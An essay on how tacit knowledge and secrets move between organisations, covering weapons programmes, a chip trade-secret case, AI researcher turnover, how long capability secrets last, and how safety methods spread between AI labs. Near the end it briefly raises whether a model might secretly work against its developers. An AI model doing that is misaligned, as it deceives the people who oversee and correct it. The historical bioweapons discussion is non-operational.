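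In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, the biodefence scholar cites research from the mid-1990s in which American weapons scientists said it took five to ten years to turn a civilian physicist into a weapons physicist.

The Soviet Union copied the American plutonium bomb without anyone from Los Alamos working beside its scientists, which is an obvious objection to the idea that know-how has to travel with people. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, about four years later. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos but did not test a bomb until 1952. Access to experienced people therefore can't have been the only constraint. Both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, so these dates reflect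 industrial effort at least as much as skill.

In the 1960s the American weapons laboratory at Livermore ran a more direct test, the Nth Country Experiment. It asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in about three years. But they didn't have to build it, so they never faced most of the engineering problems that had surprised the scientists at Los Alamos.

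Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, asks how essential tacit knowledge is when a country also needs fissile material, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a large construction project. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one of several changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse. That seems reasonable, because losing the designers would probably delay a country's return to nuclear weapons by some years but would not prevent it, and the country would know from the start that a bomb can work.

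An AI lab that wanted to suppress a dangerous technique could disband the team that developed it. This would make the technique harder to repeat only if the lab also deleted the code and records, and the former members would still remember that the technique had worked.

### Liang Mong-song at Samsung and SMIC

In a more recent case, from the chip industry, an expert joined a direct competitor and the courts tried to intervene. Liang Mong-song worked for nearly 20 years at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Apple and others. He played a key part in developing its FinFET process, which builds transistors with an upright fin to reduce current leakage. He left in 2009 after missing a promotion to head all of TSMC's research, according to AppleInsider's *Former TSMC engineer gave secret process technology to Samsung, court rules*.

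TIPLO's *TSMC Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), a Taiwanese law firm's summary, reports that Liang then taught at a South Korean university whose main backer is Samsung. His two-year non-compete expired in February 2011, and that July he became a chief technology officer at Samsung. TSMC sued, asking Taiwan's Intellectual Property Court to forbid him to disclose its secrets, to tell Samsung about its research staff or to work for Samsung until the end of 2015.

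The court first granted everything except the ban on working for Samsung, because the non-compete had expired. In May 2014, on appeal, it imposed the ban too, citing the university's ties to Samsung. Liang appealed, and the Supreme Court ruled against him on 24 August 2015 (date from CDRinfo's *Samsung Used TSMC's Technology To Prevail In Chip Manufacturing Race*, 2015). According to TIPLO, this was the first time a Taiwanese court had barred a former executive from working for a competitor after his non-compete had expired.

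When the final ruling came, Liang had been at Samsung for four years and the ban had about four months left. AppleInsider reported that he still held his post at the company. Samsung and TSMC were both using FinFET processes to make the main chip for Apple's next iPhones, according to 9to5Mac's *Trade secrets stolen from TSMC helped Samsung win Apple’s A9 chip business*. The ruling could no longer keep TSMC's methods out of that chip.

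It is hard to tell how much of Samsung's progress was due to Liang. The court relied on outside experts who had compared the two companies' key manufacturing processes, according to 9to5Mac, which cited the trade paper DigiTimes. Such a comparison can reveal suspicious similarities, but not how long Samsung would have needed to make the same progress without him. Samsung already had modern factories and a large research staff.

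By October 2017 Liang had moved again, to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. In *Will Mong-song Liang face another trade secrets lawsuit?*, Lien and Shen expected him to help SMIC begin FinFET production. SMIC had started work on a FinFET process before he came, but even with an expert who had done it twice, it took about two more years to reach volume production, in late 2019.

Liang's non-compete kept him away from Samsung for two years, but what he knew was still useful when it ended, because chip factories cost billions and companies use each process for years. Many AI techniques would be out of date before a two-year non-compete ended.

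### Bioweapons programmes that had the experts

Hiring an expert doesn't help much if she can't repeat her work in a new place. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found many examples of this problem when she and a colleague interviewed people who had worked on the American and Soviet bioweapons programmes. Her paper *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how a Russian institute sent samples of its anthrax weapon and detailed instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff couldn't produce the weapon until its designers came to work beside them. Achieving production took five years, and most of that time apparently went into adapting the process to local equipment and conditions. The resulting weapon differed from the original.

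Skill in one area of biology was also of limited use in another. In Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that the Soviet institute Vector recruited leading virologists who still needed about five years to learn weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists trained them. American scientists told her they had needed about two decades to know their agents well enough, although they could draw on experts from the best universities. Iraq assigned specialists in cancer and virology to work on anthrax and botulinum toxin. Both come from bacteria, so much of the specialists' knowledge didn't apply.

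Civilian laboratories have similar difficulties. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) quotes a researcher who tried to transplant genomes into cells next to the colleague who was best at it. They used the same chemicals, and he thought he was copying her movements exactly, but she got 2,000 successful colonies and he got 20. A Belgian scientist learned part of the process of synthesising poliovirus in a New York laboratory but couldn't repeat it at home. His colleagues suspected that differences in the water might be to blame. He had spent six years in New York according to the article, but about one according to the interview.

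These failures had other causes too. A secret programme has to limit who talks to whom, so people with a problem may never find the colleague who could solve it. It also tends to promote loyal people over competent ones, and a dentist once ran one of South Africa's facilities. AI labs have these problems to a much lesser degree. The need for tacit knowledge also slowed the Soviet Union, a rich and determined state, but didn't stop it. It eventually produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, according to *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book.

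After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid its weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not go to countries such as Iran or North Korea. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley first thought this sensible but later saw that where the important knowledge belonged to a team rather than any one member, keeping the team together also preserved its ability to make weapons. Splitting up the team would have scattered its members more widely, but each would have had only part of the knowledge. An AI lab that has discovered something dangerous faces a similar choice between paying the whole team to stay and moving its members to unrelated projects.

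### How well these cases fit AI

Code avoids many of the problems that the laser builders and the biologists had. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but the copy failed and nobody could find out why. A copied program will usually run on similar machines, and if it doesn't, engineers can compare the two versions line by line.

However, an engineer who changes labs can't lawfully take the code with her. She has to rebuild it from memory without using her old employer's secrets, so her position is closer to that of a visiting laser scientist. But her new colleagues already know how to train models. Collins found that laboratories with more of the relevant expertise needed fewer visits, and a leading AI lab may need only the idea. Its staff can often test an idea that is quick to explain on a small model within days, whereas the biologists sometimes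 lost weeks or months to one failed experiment.

An AI assistant can supply some of the missing skill by writing and debugging code. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that such tools will do much for would-be bioweapon makers, because beginners can't tell when the instructions are wrong and still lack hands-on skill. She accepts that the tools may help experts diagnose problems. Rival AI labs are full of experts who work mostly on computers, so her argument gives little reason to think they will struggle to copy one another.

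Biologists disagree about how long their field will depend on craft skill. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, largely share Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view, but they quote an article that describes synthetic biology as a "well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Software engineers have reduced their need for tacit knowledge much further, because they can package a solution once and let everyone else reuse it.

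Unwritten experience matters more in large training runs, which are too expensive to repeat just to learn what went wrong. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, described a faulty run in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). Its engineers were about one trillion tokens (pieces of text) into training a small language model called SmolLM3. The usual measure of training error looked fine, but the model was doing worse on tests than an even smaller one they had trained before. They eventually found that parts of the model on different chips had started from the same random numbers instead of different ones, and they restarted the run.

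The team might have noticed the fault much later if it had not had the earlier model for comparison. Hugging Face has since published the story, so others can learn this lesson without hiring its engineers. One small, open model is limited evidence about the largest training runs. But those runs are more complicated, and labs rarely publish the mistakes they make in them, so a rival has to hire someone who remembers those mistakes or risk repeating them.

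An engineer can tell her new colleagues that something is worth attempting without revealing any details. During the Cold War, Western physicists couldn't match Soviet measurements of the quality of sapphire crystals, and some thought the Soviets had made up the results. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts in Hear This Idea how a Russian scientist later visited a British laboratory and showed that the trick was to grease a thread with oil from human skin. The British group still needed about a year to get the same results, but it kept trying because it had seen the method work.

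The earlier formula for the life of a secret leaves out this period of learning, because it counts a secret as lost as soon as someone who will pass it on joins a rival. If 50 people know a technique and a rival needs another six months to make it work after hiring one of them, the median time before a rival is using it rises from 5.5 months to 11.5. If outsiders also discover it once a year on average, the median rises from 3.3 months to 6.9.

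A dangerous insight that fits in a sentence might need only a few days of testing at a lab with skilled staff. A complicated safety test could easily take the full six months, but the old lab could choose to shorten the delay by publishing the code and lending the rival an engineer who has run the test. The Canadian laboratories did much the same for the companies that licensed their laser, giving them engineers' drawings and continuing advice.

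## How often AI researchers change labs, and how fast capability secrets spread

The earlier examples assumed that each year 10% of the people who know a secret leave for a rival. Job records are good enough to check that figure for AI labs. It is harder to tell what the leavers pass on, but public dates for a few secrets about building more capable models now show roughly how long they stayed secret and how they got out.

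### AI workers across the economy

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps moves between listed companies from 2010 to 2022, using a database of about 535 million employment records. It treats a job as AI work if its title or description contains any of 213 terms, and counts a move when someone leaves such a job for another company. The 10% of companies that hired the most of these workers took 73.0% of them in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. The equivalent share for other workers stayed near 83%, so AI hiring became much more concentrated but remained less concentrated than other hiring.

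The most central companies also changed more often than in other labour markets. Li and colleagues ranked companies with PageRank, which gives a company a high score if it attracts people from other high-scoring companies. In the United States, 72.6% of companies in the top tenth for AI workers' moves were still there a year later, compared with 90.5% for other workers' moves. Some of this turnover is probably noise, since AI moves are much rarer and a handful of recruits can change a company's rank. If AI labs follow the same pattern, know-how collects in a few companies, but a lab can't be sure which companies those will be in three years.

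The study can't confirm this for AI labs, because it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed companies, and merges DeepMind with the rest of Alphabet. It stops in 2022 because later records of job changes are patchier, so it misses nearly everything since ChatGPT. Many of the people in it did work far removed from frontier AI, and its ten most central American companies included JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors.

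Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, studied about 16,000 American firms to see whether AI workers bring useful knowledge with them when they change jobs. They found that a firm became more productive when it hired AI workers from firms that had invested heavily in AI. The gain was two to three times the equivalent for traditional IT staff. It came mostly from recruits whose old employers had few layers of management and ran many quick experiments, while recruits from other firms brought little benefit.

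Leading AI labs probably resemble the first kind of employer, so their former staff may be unusually good at bringing know-how to new employers. But most firms in the study were presumably learning to use AI rather than competing to build the best models, and a firm that already has experts may gain less from hiring another.

### How many people leave a leading lab

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn profiles, measured what share of each lab's recruits were still there two years after joining. The recruits joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The last column of the table converts the result into a yearly rate, assuming the same share left in each of the two years.

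| Company | Still there after two years | Implied departures a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 20% |

More than four in five people at each of the three AI labs therefore stayed in a typical year. Meta's figure is a poor measure of retention among AI researchers, because it covers every kind of job and includes people the company laid off in 2022 and 2023. For comparison, SignalFire (2026) puts attrition among engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9%.

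These rates include people who left to join universities or start-ups, or to take a long holiday. By Zeki's count, 60% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. At a departure rate of 12%, about 7% of staff would leave for one of those three rivals each year. If the same share of OpenAI's leavers went to rivals, the figure would be about 11%. The two sources cover different people and years, but the assumed 10% looks about right.

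Zeki's data on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies offer a rough check on SignalFire's figures (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). OpenAI hired 5.7 people in these roles in 2025 for each one who left, and its research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year. A lab that grows from 100 people to 197 at that hiring ratio must lose about 21 people, or 14% of its average headcount. For Anthropic, with 22 hires per departure and growth of 152% a year, the same calculation gives about 4%. Neither result is precise, because the growth rates are averages over several years and the hiring ratios are for one. OpenAI's departure rate is still well above Anthropic's, as in SignalFire's data, though both rates are somewhat lower than SignalFire's.

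SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were growing their engineering teams only two to three times faster than they were losing people. For Anthropic, that is hard to reconcile with another firm's count of 22 hires per departure. The two firms probably count different people as engineers and cover different periods. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned that the young labs' small headcounts and short histories make retention difficult to assess.

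Zeki also leaves out managers and executives, who may know more about a lab's plans than anyone else. Both firms rely on public profiles, which people can leave blank or update late, and a researcher who joins a competitor to work on something secret has some reason to do so.

SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. Know-how therefore had many more chances to reach Anthropic from these two older labs than to move in the opposite direction. SignalFire doesn't report how many people moved, so the ratios could rest on a few dozen moves. They also predate the very large offers that Meta made to researchers in the summer of 2025.

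### The moves of 2026

Noam Shazeer's move from Google DeepMind to OpenAI in June 2026 was one of several that month. Two days after he announced it, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, said he was joining Anthropic. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him. By August, 13 of the 29 named authors of the AlphaFold2 paper had left DeepMind, according to Zeki. That month Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three well-known colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a new company.

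Several of these people left in groups, which may have let them take more of a shared method than one person could. According to Axios, such researchers bring not only technical knowledge but also judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments and the ability to recruit other scientists.

Some people have left OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab and then returned. Mira Murati had hired about 20 people from OpenAI before she announced Thinking Machines in February 2025, according to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025). In January 2026, Barret Zoph and two colleagues left Thinking Machines for OpenAI, where they had worked before. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, that money was the main reason and that OpenAI was offering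 "insane packages". By June, Zoph was leaving OpenAI again. That summer, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. She then rejoined OpenAI, reportedly to work on using AI systems to improve their successors.

A researcher who returns to a former lab can carry know-how in both directions. The founders of Thinking Machines brought the start-up what they had learned at OpenAI by late 2024, and those who returned to OpenAI knew what the start-up had tried since. Outsiders can't easily tell what either company gained. Thinking Machines had released only one product by January 2026, a tool for adapting existing models. Kahn and Goldman suggest that young labs may struggle to get enough chips. If so, a start-up could know how to train a leading model but be unable to do it.

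Journalists mostly cover job moves by famous researchers, and they seldom report what those researchers knew. An engineer who spent two years fixing failed training runs may be more useful to a rival lab than a Nobel laureate in chemistry, but her move is unlikely to make the news.

### The Chinchilla result

A better way to find out how long know-how stays inside a lab is to follow one algorithmic insight, a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. In March 2022, DeepMind published an important one about how large a language model should be and how much text it should train on, given a fixed amount of computing power. Every developer of language models faced this choice.

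The computing needed to train a model is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are a model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. With a fixed computing budget, a developer can double one only by halving the other. Most developers had put extra computing mainly into bigger models. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its new model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it performed better with about the same amount of computing. *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) presented the result on DeepMind's website two weeks after the paper came out.

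The practical lesson was to train smaller models on more text. An engineer could have told a rival lab this in one sentence, and the rival could have checked it with a series of small training runs.

Buck writes in *How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew DeepMind's result before DeepMind published it. He doesn't say how long they had known or how they found out. They may have heard it from someone who had moved from DeepMind, or from a friend who worked there. But OpenAI had published a study of the same question in 2020, and several of the people behind it went on to found Anthropic, so both labs had the skills and the motive to find the error in that study themselves.

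*Is the scaling race finally on?*, an outsider's public post from the week after Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, pointed out that developers had spent a year reproducing GPT-3 without publishing anything much larger, and that the new result explained this. Perhaps some labs had stopped building bigger models because they already knew the result. But others had continued. The paper mentions the recent Megatron-Turing model, which had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. Its developers, Microsoft and Nvidia, evidently either hadn't heard of the result or hadn't acted on it. The insight seems to have reached a couple of leading labs early and everyone else through the paper.

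### Reasoning models

OpenAI kept its next big discovery private for longer. Its researchers found that a model gets much better at mathematics and programming if it writes out its reasoning before answering and if reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, rewards it for reasoning that leads to correct answers. An early version, known as Q*, existed by November 2023. OpenAI released o1, the first product to use the method, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model whose weights anyone could download, and a paper describing its training.

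The method therefore stayed private for at least ten months, and a public version appeared four months later. During those ten months, rumours about Q* reached the press and OpenAI staff continued to leave for rivals, including the safety researcher Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic in May 2024, but no competitor released a similar model. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies knew about the method. This is hearsay, but if true, staff moves and rumours had not spread the method far.

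Under the earlier assumptions, a method known to 50 people has a 29% chance of staying secret for ten months, so this case is not surprising. One case can't show whether those assumptions are right. Rivals may also have learned of the method early and needed months to make it work, in which case the secret leaked before anyone outside could tell.

Once OpenAI began selling o1, competitors knew that the approach worked and could measure how well. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users, which made it harder to copy, yet DeepSeek matched it in about four months. DeepSeek probably didn't do this by hiring OpenAI's staff, since Kahn and Goldman note that Chinese labs do not compete for the same pool of people.

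Buck also gives the example of GPT-4. OpenAI finished the model's main training about seven months before releasing it, so its staff knew for that long that a model this capable was possible. He thinks OpenAI's researchers also learned long before others that scaling up a certain kind of training for AI agents would not by itself produce huge gains. Competitors can't infer a disappointing result like this from a product.

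### What insiders know before everyone else

Most of what people inside a lab know gets out sooner than this, or matters less. Buck tried to estimate the value of an insider's knowledge by comparing a job at a leading lab, with access to its private information, to a crystal ball that showed him everything outsiders would know some months later, including rumours. He would find the two equally useful if the crystal ball showed him about 2.5 months ahead.

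He thinks insiders' most important advantage is in safety, because they know how their lab trains current models to behave, what goes wrong and what the company does about it. He thinks they learn about new abilities only slightly before outsiders do, since competition now pushes labs to release models soon after testing them. Anthropic, for example, published test results for its Mythos model a month after it began using the model internally. He ranks their advantage in algorithms last, partly because models with public weights are not far behind and partly because few algorithmic secrets have mattered for safety.

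An employee learns her own lab's secrets but, like anyone else, has to wait for its competitors' secrets to get out. Labs also divide knowledge internally so that few people hold all of it. Buck guesses that a technical employee still closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outsider like him and the lab's chief executive.

The 2.5-month figure is Buck's own judgement. He says it is close to the median view of the lab employees he has asked, and he would like someone to do a proper survey. His position is also unusual, because he talks to lab researchers all the time and hears their gossip. Someone without those friends would learn much more than he would by joining a lab.

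The estimate also doesn't measure what an engineer is worth to a rival. Buck asked what would help him make AI safer, but a rival mostly wants to build a better model, and the algorithms Buck ranks last could easily matter most for that. How long secrets last also varies widely around the average. A secret like the training method behind o1 can last more than a year, while much else is public within weeks. If the typical time before others find a lab's secret or something better replaces it is anywhere near 2.5 months, most secrets would expire within the six to twelve months for which DeepMind has reportedly held back some departing employees.

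### How far behind the open-weight models are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a more objective measure of how long a lead lasts. For each important open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a closed model on public sale had scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that model's score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

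Open-weight developers have kept up this pace for some time. By the same measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months on its own index in the first part of 2026.

Estimates of how far open models lag depend heavily on the test, though. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 just 71 days behind in July 2024, which would make it a match for OpenAI's GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* found that the same model had only just overtaken the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that open models reached GPT-4o's level in December, about seven months after its release. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can train their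 models towards questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the fairer guide to ability.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI in October 2026, found that the best open-weight model on hacking and related tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap may be wider in cybersecurity because closed labs restrict what their models will do in this field, which leaves less for others to copy.

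For a dangerous ability, this lag is roughly the time between its first appearance in a closed product and the release of a model with that ability that anyone can download. The labs may have had the ability for longer, because Raschka and Epoch AI can test only what the labs have released.

### Papers, gossip and copied outputs

An open-weight developer can catch up without hiring anyone from a leading lab, for example by reading published papers, as developers did with Chinchilla. But labs have become more reluctant to publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers. Open-weight developers now catch up in less than six months on most general tests, so by the time an embargoed paper appears, it may mainly confirm what competitors have already worked out.

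Secrets spread faster through gossip than through job changes. Buck often hears good gossip about one AI company from friends at another, and researchers occasionally tell him things that sound like leaks of important secrets. Earlier job changes probably created many of these friendships. Secrets can also leak in job interviews. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and Apple alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of people it was considering hiring.

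A developer can also copy a closed model's behaviour through distillation. It pays for access, collects a very large number of the model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Buck thinks open-weight developers have probably done a lot of this. If so, they are further behind in algorithms than their models' test scores suggest, because they can copy a model's answers without learning how the original lab trained it.

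American labs strengthened their defences against distillation in 2026. Chinese companies then went about two months without releasing a model that attracted much attention, and some people took this as proof that they had depended on copying. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, 佘 (2026) treats the release as a clear counterexample and repeats Moonshot's statement that the gains in the earlier K3 came from its own design work. The timing counts against the idea that Moonshot relied only on copying. But the company could have kept using answers it had collected from American models before the defences were strengthened, and it has an obvious interest in crediting its own engineers.

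Finally, competitors can make the same discovery independently, because leading labs work on similar problems with similar tools.

### How much to credit to movement

No one has tested how staff moves affect the spread of secrets between AI labs, as Singh and Agrawal did for patents. Ideally, a researcher would pick a technique with a known starting date, find the labs that hired someone who knew it, and check whether they began using it sooner than labs that didn't. But labs don't announce when they start using a technique, and the people who know who brought it have good legal reasons to keep quiet.

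The Chinese labs come closest to a comparison group because they hire few people from the leading American labs. They still match the American labs' models on general tests about three months after release. A lab that hires a rival's engineer on the day the rival's new model comes out would probably have caught up within those three months anyway, so hiring her can't save it much more time than that. In cybersecurity, the limit would be six or seven months. An engineer who moves before the release can save her new employer more time. Someone who had taken OpenAI's reasoning method to another lab in November 2023 could have put that lab up to 14 months ahead of the public version.

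With these lags, the earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how often a departing employee is the first to let a secret out. If outsiders catch up in a median of three months without hiring anyone, then r, the rate at which they find the secret, is about 2.8 a year. In the earlier example with 50 people and a 30% chance that a leaver's knowledge gets used, departures cause 1.5 leaks a year. A leaver is therefore first 35% of the time, which is 1.5 / (1.5 + 2.8). The table shows the same calculation with fewer people, with the 5% chance of a leak suggested by the recruiters in the field experiment, and with a median of six and a half months for cybersecurity.

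| People who know | Chance that a leaver's knowledge gets used | Leaver is first, general abilities | Leaver is first, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 35% | 54% |
| 50 | 5% | 8% | 16% |
| 5 | 30% | 5% | 10% |

On these assumptions, a capability secret usually doesn't first get out through people changing labs after a release. With 50 people who talk fairly freely, movement is almost as likely as not to be the first route, and in cybersecurity it is the most likely one. Movement's true share for a single technique is probably higher than the table suggests, because the lags overstate how fast outsiders discover the technique itself. A developer that copies a model's answers has caught up on the tests but hasn't learned the technique. But the table also leaves out gossip between people who stay in their jobs, which would reduce the leavers' share.

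The dated cases are consistent with researchers' moves between labs playing a modest role. A paper spread the Chinchilla result to most of the industry, and nobody has shown how OpenAI and Anthropic learned it earlier. The reasoning method spread through a product launch, followed by DeepSeek's own work and its paper. There is no public evidence in either case that a particular recruit carried the secret to a competitor. Such evidence would be hard to find, so its absence proves little, but movement clearly wasn't necessary for either secret to become common knowledge.

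All this applies to knowledge that a lab has built into a released product. While a lab keeps a model to itself, competitors can't copy its answers or try to match its test scores, so researchers changing jobs and gossip account for a larger share of the risk. Buck expects labs to become more secretive if one of them pulls ahead by using AI to speed up its own research, because that lab would be under less pressure to release its best models. Competitors also have nothing to copy when a lab discovers a dangerous ability and decides never to release it. Outsiders may still discover it independently, but until then it can leave the lab only through the people who know about it or through stolen files.

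## How safety methods and practices have spread between labs

Labs publish more of their safety work than of their methods for building stronger models, and many of the people who work on safety are well known, so it is easier to trace how a safety technique or rule spread from one lab to another. A lab can learn a technique or rule from new recruits or a paper, or adopt it because governments, customers or competitors expect it.

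### Training from human feedback

In June 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system on human judgements instead of a hand-written goal. A person compares two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the system trains to get high scores from that model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to teach Atari games and simulated robot movements, with human feedback on about 0.1% of what the system did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presented the method as a step towards safe AI, because a slightly wrong goal can lead to dangerous behaviour.

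The two labs made the method freely available even though they were rivals. DeepMind (2017) argued that safety research needs to be open so that as many labs as possible adopt the best practices.

At least four of the paper's six authors also changed employers. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown helped found Anthropic, and Jan Leike went from DeepMind to OpenAI and later to Anthropic. Half of the six have therefore worked at Anthropic, which did not exist when they wrote the paper. Paul Christiano left OpenAI to start a research non-profit and then worked for the US government. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI.

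OpenAI described InstructGPT, a language model trained on human feedback, in early 2022. Anthropic described a similar assistant that April, and DeepMind did so in September. All three had employed co-authors of the 2017 paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences." Meta had not, and it first described the method in detail for one of its own large chat models in July 2023. This order is consistent with those researchers giving their labs a head start. But the first three labs were also ahead of Meta in language models generally, and Meta had less reason to hurry before ChatGPT showed how popular such a model could be. The paper was enough for a lab with good engineers to adopt the method once it had a commercial reason to do so.

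### Who left OpenAI for Anthropic

Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020, partly because they thought it was putting commercial success ahead of safety, according to Fortune (2025). They may have taken most of OpenAI's safety know-how with them.

Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI employee, disputed this in August 2022 in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. OpenAI's main alignment team, which worked on getting models to do what people intend, had seven members at the time of the split. Four were still at OpenAI when Hilton wrote, and none were at Anthropic. He estimated that OpenAI by then had about 30 people doing alignment research and 100 making models more capable.

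Critics replied that counting one team missed the most important departures. Dario Amodei had been vice-president of research and had earlier led safety teams, and Daniela Amodei had overseen safety and policy. The policy director and the engineer who had led the technical work on GPT-3 also left. Others who left cared about safety but had ordinary engineering jobs, so Hilton's count omitted them. Hilton then added that the count was not meant to be complete. In March 2026 he warned that many of the post's claims no longer held and that OpenAI's leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements. Sam Altman and Mira Murati, both OpenAI leaders at the time, had reviewed a draft of the post.

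Hilton's count and the critics' list are compatible. OpenAI kept most of the small team that worked on human feedback, while Anthropic gained senior people who understood the method and knew how to train very large models. Both labs could therefore use the method after the split.

Chris Olah led OpenAI's work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, before he co-founded Anthropic. Hilton agreed that most of this work stopped at OpenAI after Olah left. Several members of Olah's team stayed, so OpenAI still had people with the skills, but most of them were doing other work, and the company had lost the person who made interpretability a priority. OpenAI published new interpretability research in 2023.

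### Training against written principles

In December 2022 Anthropic published a method called constitutional AI. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers against a list of written principles, and a model then does much of the judging of which of two answers is better. In May 2023 Anthropic published the principles it was using for its Claude models. Some came from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Others came from a competitor's paper, in which DeepMind had published rules for Sparrow, its chatbot of September 2022. Lazzaro (2024) reports in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that in a later experiment Anthropic asked American adults which principles a model should follow and trained a small version of Claude on their suggestions.

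OpenAI published a comparable document, the Model Spec, in May 2024. That December it described a way to train its reasoning models to recall its written safety rules and apply them before answering. This approach clearly resembles Anthropic's work, but OpenAI could have developed it independently. It had been writing instructions for its human raters for years, and giving such instructions to the model itself is a fairly natural next step.

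Some know-how may also have moved with people. Amelia Glaese, the first author of the Sparrow paper, had joined OpenAI by 2024. She and Andrea Vallone, who has since moved to Anthropic, were both authors of OpenAI's paper on its reasoning models. What either of them added is hard to say, since all three labs had published their rules and an outline of the training.

Buck writes that very little is publicly known about how the leading companies do character training, which gives a model lasting traits such as honesty or curiosity. Anyone can read what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, but the public knows much less about which examples the company trains on, or how it combines this training with the reinforcement learning that makes the model more capable. Buck thinks this combination could matter for judging whether a model might secretly work against its developers.

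Buck also thinks that relatively little information has been widely known across the leading labs without being public. If researchers regularly took training details with them when they changed labs, the labs should by now share a large stock of private knowledge. His impression suggests that they don't, at least for the details that affect safety. But he works outside the labs, and people who had brought over a former employer's methods would have good reason not to tell him.

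The details may also matter less than outsiders think. Some lab employees told Buck that what they had learned inside the labs moderately changed their view of the risk from misaligned models, while others said their view had not changed much.

### Jan Leike's research programme

Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had co-led its superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It never delivered this, according to Lazzaro, and it disbanded the team after both leaders left.

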